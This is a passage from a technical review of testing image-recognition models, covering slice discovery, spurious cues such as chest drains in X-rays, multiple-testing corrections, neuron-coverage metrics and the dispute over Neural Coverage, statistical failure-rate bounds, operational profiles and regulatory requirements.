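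Domino therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the known weaknesses, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security. For misleading cues, Domino also did worse than a much simpler method that sorts images by correct label and prediction. This makes sense for the birds, because most of the images wrongly labelled "bird" may be pictures of empty sky.

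### Grouping errors by mistaken concepts

Domino uses CLIP to choose a phrase for each group, so the phrase may have little to do with why the tested model failed. In a set of celebrity portraits, the best phrase for one group of misclassified women was "man". Konforti and colleagues instead use concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "medium size" or "lake" and then use only these predictions to determine the class. An error must therefore come from a wrongly predicted concept or from the step that combines the concepts.

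For misclassified images, CB-SLICE changes one predicted concept at a time to find the concepts that most affect the predicted class. It then clusters the images by the model's confidence in those concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts whose change would move images out of it.

The standard measure is Precision@10. The tester takes the ten images that best fit a discovered slice and calculates the share that belong to the known weak slice. The second figure in each table cell is the same share for the whole discovered slice. The results are for one of the two ways of training the concept models.

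| Images | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| Celebrity portraits (CelebA) | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors (MetaShift) | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

CB-SLICE has an advantage in this comparison because it sorts only errors, where weak slices are common, whereas Domino sorts all the images. Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Domino scores 0.53 to 0.72 on Waterbirds in this comparison, depending on the model, but a perfect 1.00 in *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Part of the reason may be that Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training set, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare.

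The concepts can reveal a less obvious cause of errors. In one slice, the model had labelled land birds on water as water birds. The background alone doesn't explain these errors, because the model got about 80% of all land birds on water right. In this slice, it had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the birds with that label are water birds. In the digit task, where the model adds two digits, CB-SLICE found a weakness that nobody had planted. The model read some threes on the right as twos and gave 5 instead of 6.

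The method needs a concept bottleneck model and images with labelled concepts. Developers who use an ordinary classifier would have to train a second model, which may have different weaknesses from the first.

### Guessing the failure first

In object detection, a failure often depends on how things in an image relate to each other, as when a person partly hides a bicycle. Zhang and colleagues at Apple start with descriptions rather than clusters. Their tool uses a language model to write descriptions of conditions that might cause failures, based on general knowledge and captions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each description, and the tool keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

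The researchers tested this on failures that experts had sorted into 21 groups during 1,500 hours of annotation for detection and a related task. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which combines simple tags such as "bicycle" and "hidden". A language model judged 74% of GH-ESD's 102 proposed slices relevant to a known group, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. The test set is easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues removed unrelated errors by replacing all predictions outside the known groups with correct answers.

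The slices also helped repair models. Ordinary retraining on pictures of bicycles raised a detector's average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Retraining with more weight on bicycles partly hidden by people raised it to 33.6. The two runs also differed in training method, so the slice may not account for all of the extra gain.

### Misleading cues

A model can identify an object correctly by relying on some other cue in the image. If most photographs of cows show grass, a classifier can do well by recognising grass, and a test set of similar photographs will not reveal this. To expose the model's reliance on a cue, the tester changes the cue and leaves the object unchanged.

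*Noise or Signal* (2020) did this for the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. The researchers cut out the objects and made two new sets. In one, each object gets a background from another picture of its own class. In the other, the background comes from a random class, so it says nothing about the right answer. The difference is the background gap:

background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

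If a classifier gets 90% right with same-class backgrounds and 78% with random ones, the gap is 12 points. Cutting and pasting leaves visible edges in both sets, which may cause errors by themselves, but their effect largely cancels out when the two sets are compared. Comparing the random set with the original photographs would be misleading because the originals don't have these edges.

The study found that classifiers could often identify the class from the background alone, and that mismatched backgrounds caused errors. A tester can also remove the background entirely. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise to measure how much a model recognises from the object itself.

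The best-known medical case concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. According to *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), 80% of the pneumothorax cases in a large public collection had a drain. A classifier can therefore score well by detecting the drain. But patients with a drain are already being treated, so the classifier is most useful for patients without one. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that a classifier performed far worse on cases without drains than it did overall.

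Some of that gap may come from the labels. When a radiologist checked them, 90% of the pneumothorax labels were right overall, but only 60% of those on images without drains were. Even a perfect classifier would match only 60% of those labels, so a tester should have an expert relabel a weak slice before attributing the errors to the model.

Editing a drain out of an X-ray is harder than swapping a background, but a tester can choose images so that drains are equally common in the groups being compared. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), slice discovery identified drains as a possible reason why a classifier performed differently for men and women. The difference was statistically significant with the natural mix of images (p < 0.001) but not when drains were balanced (p > 0.1). This supports the explanation, although a difference may still exist even if it is not statistically significant.

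Written reports can also reveal such cues. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) finds sentences in radiology reports that match the images a classifier gets right more closely than the images it gets wrong. For pneumothorax, many of these sentences mentioned chest tubes, and a language model used them to propose the tube as the cue.

Larger models still have this problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested models trained on large image collections by adding a simple classifier to each and leaving the rest unchanged. Most did well on small pneumothoraces when the patient had a chest tube, but none did better than guessing when there was no tube.

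### Twelve bad slices by chance

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of images wrong, and the errors have no pattern. A random slice of 50 images will contain 2.5 errors on average, but about 1.2% of such slices will contain seven or more by chance. Seven errors is an error rate of 14%, nearly three times the average. If a tester examines 1,000 random slices, about 12 will look this bad, and somebody will probably find an explanation for each even though they all arose by chance.

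Automatic tools make it easy to examine thousands of slices, but some slices will score badly by chance. If HiBug2's 3,666 combinations had no effect on accuracy, and each had 50 images and a true accuracy of 95%, about 43 would still score 86% or less. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) points out that even eight tests at the usual 5% level give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Worst-slice accuracy has the same weakness, because it is the lowest of many uncertain figures. With 100 independent slices of the same size and true accuracy, there is a 69% chance that the worst one scores 86% or less.

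An algorithm that groups misclassified images together will produce slices with high error rates even when the errors are random. The error rate on the images used to find a slice is therefore poor evidence that the model is weak on that kind of image.

The most direct remedy is to test each suspicious slice on fresh images. Of the 12 false slices, another 1.2% would have seven or more errors in 50 new images, which is 0.14 slices on average. But a small fresh sample also loses real weaknesses. The table compares a meaningless slice with one whose true error rate is 14%:

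| Rule for reporting a slice | Chance for a meaningless slice | Chance for a weak slice |
|---|---|---|
| At least 7 errors in 50 images | 1.2% | 56% |
| At least 11 errors in 50 images | 0.003% | 8% |
| At least 18 errors in 200 images | 1.2% | 99% |

The rule of 11 errors comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of slices. With 1,000 slices, the chance for each slice can be only 0.005%. The correction prevents almost all false alarms but misses 92% of slices as weak as the one in the table.

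A milder correction limits the share of false alarms among the slices reported. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this. The tester calculates a p-value for each slice, the probability of a result at least that bad if the slice were ordinary, and sorts the values from smallest to largest. The tester then finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × α

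and reports the first k slices. Here m is the number of slices tested and α is the accepted share of false alarms. With 1,000 slices and α = 10%, the tester can report 20 slices if the twentieth p-value is at most 0.002. As *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) explains, about 90% of the groups reported at this level should have a real gap.

A tiny difference can also be statistically significant if the slice is large enough, so Chung and colleagues require a minimum difference as well. They rank large slices with short descriptions first. Their tool is for tabular data, but the same rules work for images labelled with properties.

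Many tools also ignore slices below a minimum size. *AutoSlicer* (2022) uses such a limit to shorten its search. The limit also reduces noise, but it can hide a rare group that matters, such as wheelchair users in a set of street scenes. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' risks, the largest gaps appeared in comparisons where the smallest group had only 30 to 45 patients, too few to support a firm claim. The paper recommends that auditors in this position state that they cannot tell whether there is no gap or too little data to detect one.

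Searching specifically for images of a rare group takes much less work than collecting images at random until there are enough of them. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates that, with random collection, a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of cases needs 100 times as many cases as testing that group alone. If wheelchair users appear in 1% of street scenes, a tester would need about 20,000 random scenes to get 200 pictures of them.

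### Whether people's explanations hold up

A person still has to look at each slice and describe the kind of image the model gets wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and another tool, PlaneSpot, on its errors. For comparison, they made slices of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices, with up to 20 pictures per slice, and described the group of images on which they thought the model did badly.

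The researchers then searched for further pictures that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
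| All | 51% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The 73% is consistent with the 36% of known slices that Domino found in its own evaluation, because a description can be correct even if it misses most of the model's weaknesses.

Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the pictures in a slice clearly belonged together. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out the model's errors within a group and leave out its successes. For example, a slice might show 20 giraffes behind trees that the model missed, although it found hundreds of others behind trees.

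The three people who looked at each slice also often disagreed about what they saw. They all gave the same explanation, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the slices from the two tools, and they gave three different explanations for 30%. Before spending money on new pictures of giraffes behind trees, a developer should look for such pictures that the model got right.

The participants were students who did not know the model, and developers might do better with their own models. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained models with planted weaknesses and found that the number and kind of these weaknesses also affected how well the tools worked.

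### Choosing which images to label

All these methods need labelled images, but a developer may have a million unlabelled pictures from a fleet of cars and enough money to label 5,000. *DeepGini* (2019) ranks the pictures by how uncertain the model is, so that people label likely errors first. The score is

ξ = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to class i. With two classes and probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.495, close to the maximum of 0.5. With 0.98 and 0.02, it is 0.039. The calculation needs only the model's ordinary output. In the paper's experiments, retraining on images from the top of this ranking improved the models more than retraining on images from the top of rankings based on neuron coverage.

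Confident errors end up at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose a classifier that relies on chest drains is given an image of an untreated collapsed lung and assigns a probability of 0.98 to "no pneumothorax". The score is 0.039, the same as for a healthy patient classified correctly with the same confidence, so nobody will label the image. Accuracy fell on unfamiliar subtypes while confidence hardly dropped, which suggests that such errors can be common when conditions change.

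A developer can keep part of the budget for images chosen at random, say 1,000 of the 5,000. Only these give a fair estimate of accuracy, because the others were chosen for looking difficult. The random images will also include some confident errors, but few from a rare slice. If untreated collapsed lungs make up 0.5% of the X-rays, 1,000 random images will contain about five. A developer who already suspects the drains are causing errors would do better to have somebody pick out X-rays without them.

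## When has a vision model been tested enough?

Testers can always search longer for failures or label more random images. There are two main ways to decide when to stop. One is to measure coverage, the share of the network's internal activity, or of the conditions it will operate in, that the tests have exercised. The other is to use statistics to estimate how low a failure rate the test results support.

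### Counting active neurons

For ordinary software, coverage usually means the share of the program's code that the tests run. If no test runs a line, any mistake in it stays hidden. *DeepXplore* (2017) illustrates this with a program that fails on only one input value, which random tests would almost never hit.

A neural network has no such lines to count, so the paper counts neurons instead. A neuron is a small computing unit that combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. It counts as activated if its output is above a threshold, which the tester chooses:

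neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test activates) / (all neurons)

The formula printed in the paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but the accompanying text makes clear that one test is enough.

Take a toy network with four neurons in one layer. The table lists the outputs for three test images, along with the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training images:

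| Neuron | Range in training | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 to 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 0 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, image 1 activates only A, so coverage is 1/4. Image 2 adds B and image 3 adds C, raising coverage to 3/4. If the tester raises the threshold to 5, only B's output of 6 counts, and coverage for the same tests falls to 1/4.

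A fourth image that activates D would bring coverage at the lower threshold to 100%, but four images can show at most four of the 16 possible on/off combinations of four neurons. *DeepXplore* illustrates the need for coverage with a network that tells faces from cars. The network might go wrong on a clown, because few images activate the neurons for "nose" and "red" together. Yet an ordinary face and a red car can cover the two neurons separately, so full neuron coverage does not require a picture of a clown.

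### Finer measures and surprise

Later measures divide a neuron's output more finely or look at several neurons at once. Applied to the toy network, they give very different results:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Sections of each neuron's training range that the tests reach (here two halves per neuron) | 5 of 8 |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs below or above the training range | 1 of 8 |
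| Strong activation coverage | Neurons with an output above their training range | 1 of 4 |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that were among the k most active in their layer (here k = 1) | 3 of 4 |
| Top-k patterns | Different combinations of most active neurons | 3 |

The percentages range from 12.5% to 75% for the same three images. Some targets may also be impossible to reach. Many networks use neurons that never output a negative number. If the toy network does too, no test can push a neuron's output below its training range, so boundary coverage cannot exceed 4 of 8.

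Surprise adequacy compares a whole layer's response to a test image with its responses to the training images. One version estimates how densely the training responses cluster around the new one, and a low density means a surprising image. Another measures the distance between responses. The idea is that a good test should be surprising but still related to the training data.

Surprise coverage divides the range of these scores into buckets and is the percentage of buckets that contain at least one test image. If the tester splits scores from 0 to 100 into ten buckets and the test images fall into four of them, coverage is 40%. If the tester raises the upper limit to 200 and keeps the buckets the same width, the same images cover only 20%.

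### Does higher coverage reveal more faults?

Full neuron coverage can be very easy to reach. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) needed only two images to activate every neuron of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, at a threshold of 0. They then found many more failures, which a tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed.

One proposed measure, stricter than neuron coverage, uses on-off combinations of three neurons, two in one layer and one in the next. On three models that classify digits, 550 generated tests reached 98.5% neuron coverage on average but only 31% on the stricter measure. The stricter measure is therefore harder to satisfy, but these results don't show that satisfying it would reveal more faults.

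The most direct test of the link comes from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard algorithms for adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards a more even spread of activity across neurons, which raises coverage. With different settings, they generated 2,095 test suites, over 200,000 images in all, for eight models that classify digits or small photographs or predict steering angles. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage were better in three respects:

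| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues found that higher neuron coverage often came with fewer successful attacks and stranger images. Predictions could also become less balanced, because some classes activate more neurons than others and a search for higher coverage pushes images towards those classes. They conclude that neuron coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, but not that it is useless.

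In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of retraining models on the tests. Across eight models and several coverage measures, higher coverage did not consistently lead to models that better resisted attack. Retraining on coverage-guided images helped against the same kind of image change, but not against attacks that follow the network's gradients, the directions in which pixel changes raise its error most. Retraining on images from gradient-based attacks helped against those attacks, but not against the coverage-guided image changes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that raising coverage did not help improve robustness.

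These studies mostly define faults as adversarial examples, so they provide less evidence about failures caused by frost or dusk. For ordinary images, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *NPC* that earlier work found existing coverage measures could not reliably distinguish test sets of the same size that contained different numbers of natural errors. Equal size matters because a larger test set will usually activate more neurons and contain more failures, so coverage and failures can rise together even if coverage has no value of its own.

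Earlier positive results may have a similar explanation. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the tools probably found so many faults because they were searching for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage. DeepXplore, for example, maximises coverage and disagreement between several models at the same time, so the number of failures it finds does not show how much coverage contributed.

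The comparison with ordinary software is uncertain because researchers disagree about code coverage. Yan and colleagues treat its link to software quality as well established, but Harel-Canada and colleagues cite evidence that it may not correlate with finding defects either. Even so, a programmer knows what an unexecuted line means, whereas the meaning of a neuron below its threshold is unclear because its output can still affect the prediction.

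Xie and colleagues try to give coverage a clearer meaning by tracing which neurons contribute most to each decision. Masking the outputs of these neurons changed 98.9% of predictions on average, so the neurons matter to the decisions. Their measure checks whether a test follows a different path through the network from the training images. It distinguished test sets with different numbers of natural errors, which is more relevant to reliability than success with attacks. Still, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, lists the relation between coverage and the aims of testing among the field's unsolved problems.

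### Neural Coverage and its eight requirements

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, a paper from the 2023 ICSE conference, argue that the layer, not the neuron, is the smallest meaningful unit. They set out eight requirements for a coverage measure:

1. It should describe neurons' outputs as continuous numbers, not just as on or off.
2. It should take account of correlations between neurons.
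3. It should describe how the outputs in a layer are distributed.
4. It should respond to how densely the outputs cluster.
5. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data.
6. It should suit the matrix calculations that graphics processors do quickly.
7. Updating it for a new test should be cheap.
8. It should have no settings for the user to choose.

None of the 12 earlier measures they examined meets all eight. Their own measure, Neural Coverage or NLC, is based on covariance, which describes how far two neurons' outputs vary together:

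NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σᵢⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

Here m is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, so NLC rises when individual neurons vary more and when neurons vary together.

To test whether the measures reflect variety, Yuan and colleagues made noisy copies of just 100 images from the CIFAR-10 test set. One set had 10,000 copies, as many as the real test set has images, and another had 100,000. A measure of variety should give the real images the highest score. These are the increases over the training data for a ResNet-50:

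| Measure | 10,000 real images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 2.15 points | 4.54 points | 2.52 points |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Neuron coverage gave the highest score to the largest set, although it contained only 100 different pictures. NLC ranked the sets as intended.

NLC also worked well as a guide for generating tests. On CIFAR-10, a search that kept images that raised NLC produced 10,000 images, and the classifier got 8,716 of them wrong. Random changes produced 4,730 errors in 10,000 images, and a search guided by neuron coverage produced 1,063 errors in 1,817 images. Some of these errors may not be real failures, because the automatic check accepted any image with fewer than a fifth of its pixels changed, no matter how much those pixels changed, and the random method had no check. Invalid images can also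 raise coverage, so a higher value doesn't show that the images are usable.

### Three missing properties

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC is a coverage measure. Two of the team, Kim and Yoo, had helped develop surprise adequacy, which did worse than NLC in the original comparison, but readers can check the paper's main objections with simple arithmetic.

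They argue that a coverage measure needs three properties that NLC lacks. Adding tests should never lower it, the order of the tests should not matter, and it should have a known maximum. Suppose a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests. Its variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce the variance to

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

The larger suite contains all the earlier tests, so it cannot have exercised less of the network. Yuan and colleagues anticipated this problem and updated NLC only when a new test increased it. With that rule, the same four tests give different values depending on their order. If the tests at ±5 come last, they have no effect and the value stays at 100. If they come first, the value rises to 25, then to 62.5 after the tests at ±10.

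The effect is smaller on real networks. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for three classifiers. The lowest NLC value was between 0.8% and 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.5% and 10.4% below it on ImageNet. A developer who adds a few hundred images and sees NLC rise by 3% therefore couldn't be sure that the new images caused the increase.

The third problem, which affects the decision to stop testing, is that NLC has no maximum. A value of 6,000 therefore doesn't show whether the tests have covered most of the network's behaviour or very little of it. The value can't be converted to a percentage, and values for different networks are hard to compare.

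NLC also loses much of the information it collects. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total, so the other layers hardly counted. Adding up covariances also hides which neurons vary together, since two layers with different patterns can have the same sum. The reviewers suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which reflects the volume that the outputs fill, but acknowledge that it would not solve the other problems. It would also create a new problem, because the determinant is zero if even one neuron gives the same output on every test, as D does in the toy network, however much the others vary.

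### What each side concedes

Kim and colleagues also dispute how the original paper ranked test sets. A suite made up only of unusual images may find many faults but cover little ordinary behaviour, so coverage need not rise with the number of faults found. The original paper had also assumed that images with slight adversarial changes that left the model's answers intact were a weaker test than ordinary images. To challenge this ranking, Kim and colleagues created 101 mutants, which are versions of a model with deliberately inserted mistakes. Ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and the slightly changed images exposed 46. This result does not support the original paper's assumption, though a difference of two mutants does not show that the changed images are the stronger test.

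Yuan and colleagues had already replied to the objection about the maximum in the original paper. They say they did not try to set one because no amount of testing can currently rule out wrong predictions. They add that a maximum can mislead. CIFAR-10's training images alone bring a ResNet's neuron coverage to 100% at a threshold of 0.2, although they leave much of the network's possible behaviour untested. They advise raising NLC as far as possible, and regard a value that no longer increases as a sign that the tests have nearly exhausted the network's behaviour.

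A value can also stop rising because the tester has run out of new kinds of images. If every test is a blurred daytime photograph, NLC may level off long before anyone has tested images of snow. The two sides agree more about generating tests. Kim and colleagues consider the original search experiments properly designed and accept that NLC can guide a search, where the task is only to determine which of two images adds more.

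*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same difficulties with language models, noting that NLC may fall when testers add very similar samples and that a variant called NLC+ depends on the order of the inputs.

### Covering conditions instead of neurons

Coverage can also refer to the images themselves. Suppose a team lists three kinds of light, four kinds of weather and three distances to the nearest pedestrian, which makes 36 combinations. If the test set includes 27 of them, coverage is 75%, and the team can see which are missing, such as distant pedestrians in snow at night. The maps from DeepHyperion give similar information about thin or slanted digits. A team that knows only that 25% of neurons remain inactive can't tell which photographs to take.

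Condition coverage also stays the same when developers retrain the model, whereas neuron coverage can change even with the same test images. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that measures tied to a network's structure can take a lot of work because developers retrain so often. They argue that using both kinds of measure gives more assurance than relying on structure alone.

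When nobody can list the conditions to test, a generative model can supply coordinates to use instead. Kim and colleagues describe input domain coverage, which maps images into the latent space of a VAE and counts the combinations of coordinates that the tests contain. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. However, the combinations may be hard to describe in words, which would make the measure somewhat less useful in practice.

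A test set can reach 100% coverage with one photograph per combination of conditions, but that is too few to show how reliable the model is in each. If the model recognises the pedestrian in the only picture of snow at night, its failure rate in those conditions could still be 30% or more. Coverage can show that a condition is missing, but any estimate of how often the model fails depends on how many images were tested in each condition and how they were chosen.

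### Thirty thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the true failure rate in use is p. A test chosen at random from actual use then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that still fits a perfect result, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

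p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n, meaning that a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

| Independent tests, no failures | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A tester can still make the claim after one failure, but needs more tests to support it. The bound is then about 4.7/n, so claiming a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 tests. The tester should set the number of tests in advance, since someone who keeps testing until the figures look good will get a favourable result too often. If the developers retrain the model after a failure, the earlier passes no longer count, because they came from a different model.

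Independence is hard to achieve with images. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in about 17 minutes, but they show one stretch of road in one kind of weather. Altered copies have the same problem. Making ImageNet-C's 75 versions of 400 photographs also produces 30,000 images, but they show only 400 different scenes. If the tester counts each scene as one test and the model passes on all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/400, or 0.75%, rather than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent tests would give.

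The test oracle also has to detect every failure, which neither metamorphic relations nor human labels can guarantee. About 12% of ImageNet's original validation labels are wrong, for example, so they cannot support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Tests chosen to cause failures

The calculation assumes that each test image is as likely to cause a failure as an image met in use. A search deliberately looks for images that cause failures, so the assumption doesn't hold. If DeepHyperion bends digits until a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 wrong, that doesn't mean the classifier fails on 20% of real handwriting. A perfect result on 30,000 images from a search also doesn't show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because the search may have tried only slanted digits and none of the smudged ones that people actually write.

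Testers can correct for how they selected images if they know how likely each image was to be picked. For example, if a team makes each night scene ten times as likely to be picked as each day scene, it can give each night scene a tenth of the weight when calculating the overall failure rate. Testers can't make this correction for images found by a search, because nobody knows how likely the search was to reach a particular image or how likely that image is to occur in use.

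The failures that testing finds are still useful for repairing the model. If a requirement allows no exceptions, one valid failure also shows that the model does not meet it.

### The operational profile

To choose tests that represent actual use, a tester needs an operational profile, a list of conditions with the probability of each. Wiesbrock's ratio of cats to dogs in Germany was a simple example. Suppose a driving model works in these conditions:

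| Condition | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 80% | 1% | 0.80% |
| Rain by day | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Night | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.55% |

The failure rate in use is 2.55%. A suite with the same number of images from each condition would show

(1% + 5% + 20%) / 3 ≈ 8.7%

The higher figure overstates the overall risk because it is calculated as if night were a third of all driving, when it is only a twentieth. Even so, night accounts for almost two-fifths of the failures.

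The equal suite can still give the right answer if the tester weights its results by the profile. With 1,000 images per condition, the weighted result has a margin of error of about 0.55 percentage points either way. A suite of 3,000 images in the proportions of actual use has almost the same margin, but it would contain only 150 night scenes. Its estimate for night, the most dangerous condition, would therefore have a margin of error of about 6.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for the equal suite.

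The answer is only as good as the profile, and a profile measured in July can be badly wrong in December.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to image classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*. Instead of a few named conditions, they divide the space of possible inputs into very small cells. For each cell c, they estimate two numbers: how likely an input in use is to fall into the cell, Op(c), and what share of the inputs in it the classifier gets wrong, λ(c). The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

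Σ Op(c) × λ(c)

If a cell receives 0.1% of all inputs and the classifier gets 2% of them wrong, the cell adds 0.002 percentage points to the overall error rate. The method also gives a confidence level for that overall rate.

This result depends on several assumptions. Each cell must be so small that all its images have the same correct label, which lets the tester generate new images around a labelled one and reuse its label. The data used to build the profile must represent future use. The estimates must also work with far fewer images than there are cells. Splitting each pixel of a 28 × 28 image of a digit into just two levels gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits, so a tester can examine only a tiny sample. The researchers demonstrate the method on simplified cases and describe their solutions to the lack of labelled data and the problem of scale as preliminary.

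### What standards and the law require

Safety standards leave the amount of testing to the developer. ISO 21448 covers road vehicle functions that can be dangerous even when nothing is broken, for example because a camera system misjudges a scene. Under this standard, developers define an acceptable level of risk and set validation targets to show whether the vehicle meets it. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers give a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the AI system meets its safety requirements. Neither document gives a number of images or a level of neuron coverage that would be enough for every vision model.

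Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no minimum score. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

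Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. This requirement fits the statistical approach better than neuron coverage, because a threshold such as one failure in 1,000, together with a confidence level, determines how many tests are needed. The Act sets neither the threshold nor the confidence level. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent tests without a failure at 95% confidence, and about 4,600 at 99%.

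These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Articles 9 and 15 will not apply directly to vision models in cars, because the Act leaves these to vehicle legislation. However, the Act requires the Commission to take the requirements in these articles into account when it writes new rules for vehicles.

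## When do reliability tests tell us more than benchmark accuracy?

A reliability test is worth running only if it shows something that benchmark accuracy does not. If the more accurate of two classifiers also performs better in fog, in a new city and with a new camera, a developer can skip the extra tests and pick that one. There is good evidence that choosing by accuracy alone often works.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 trained models by plotting their scores on the usual test set against their scores on a second set that differed from the training images in some way. For many pairs of test sets, the points fell close to a straight line. R² in the table is the share of the variation in scores on the second set that the line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

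| Usual test set | What changed in the new set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
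| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, the pattern held for both neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours. Training a network for longer, or on more images of the same kind, only moved it along the line. For shifts like these, models rank mostly the same on a second test set as on the first.

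Models still lose accuracy on the new set. The line has roughly the form

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ s × Φ⁻¹(usual accuracy) + c

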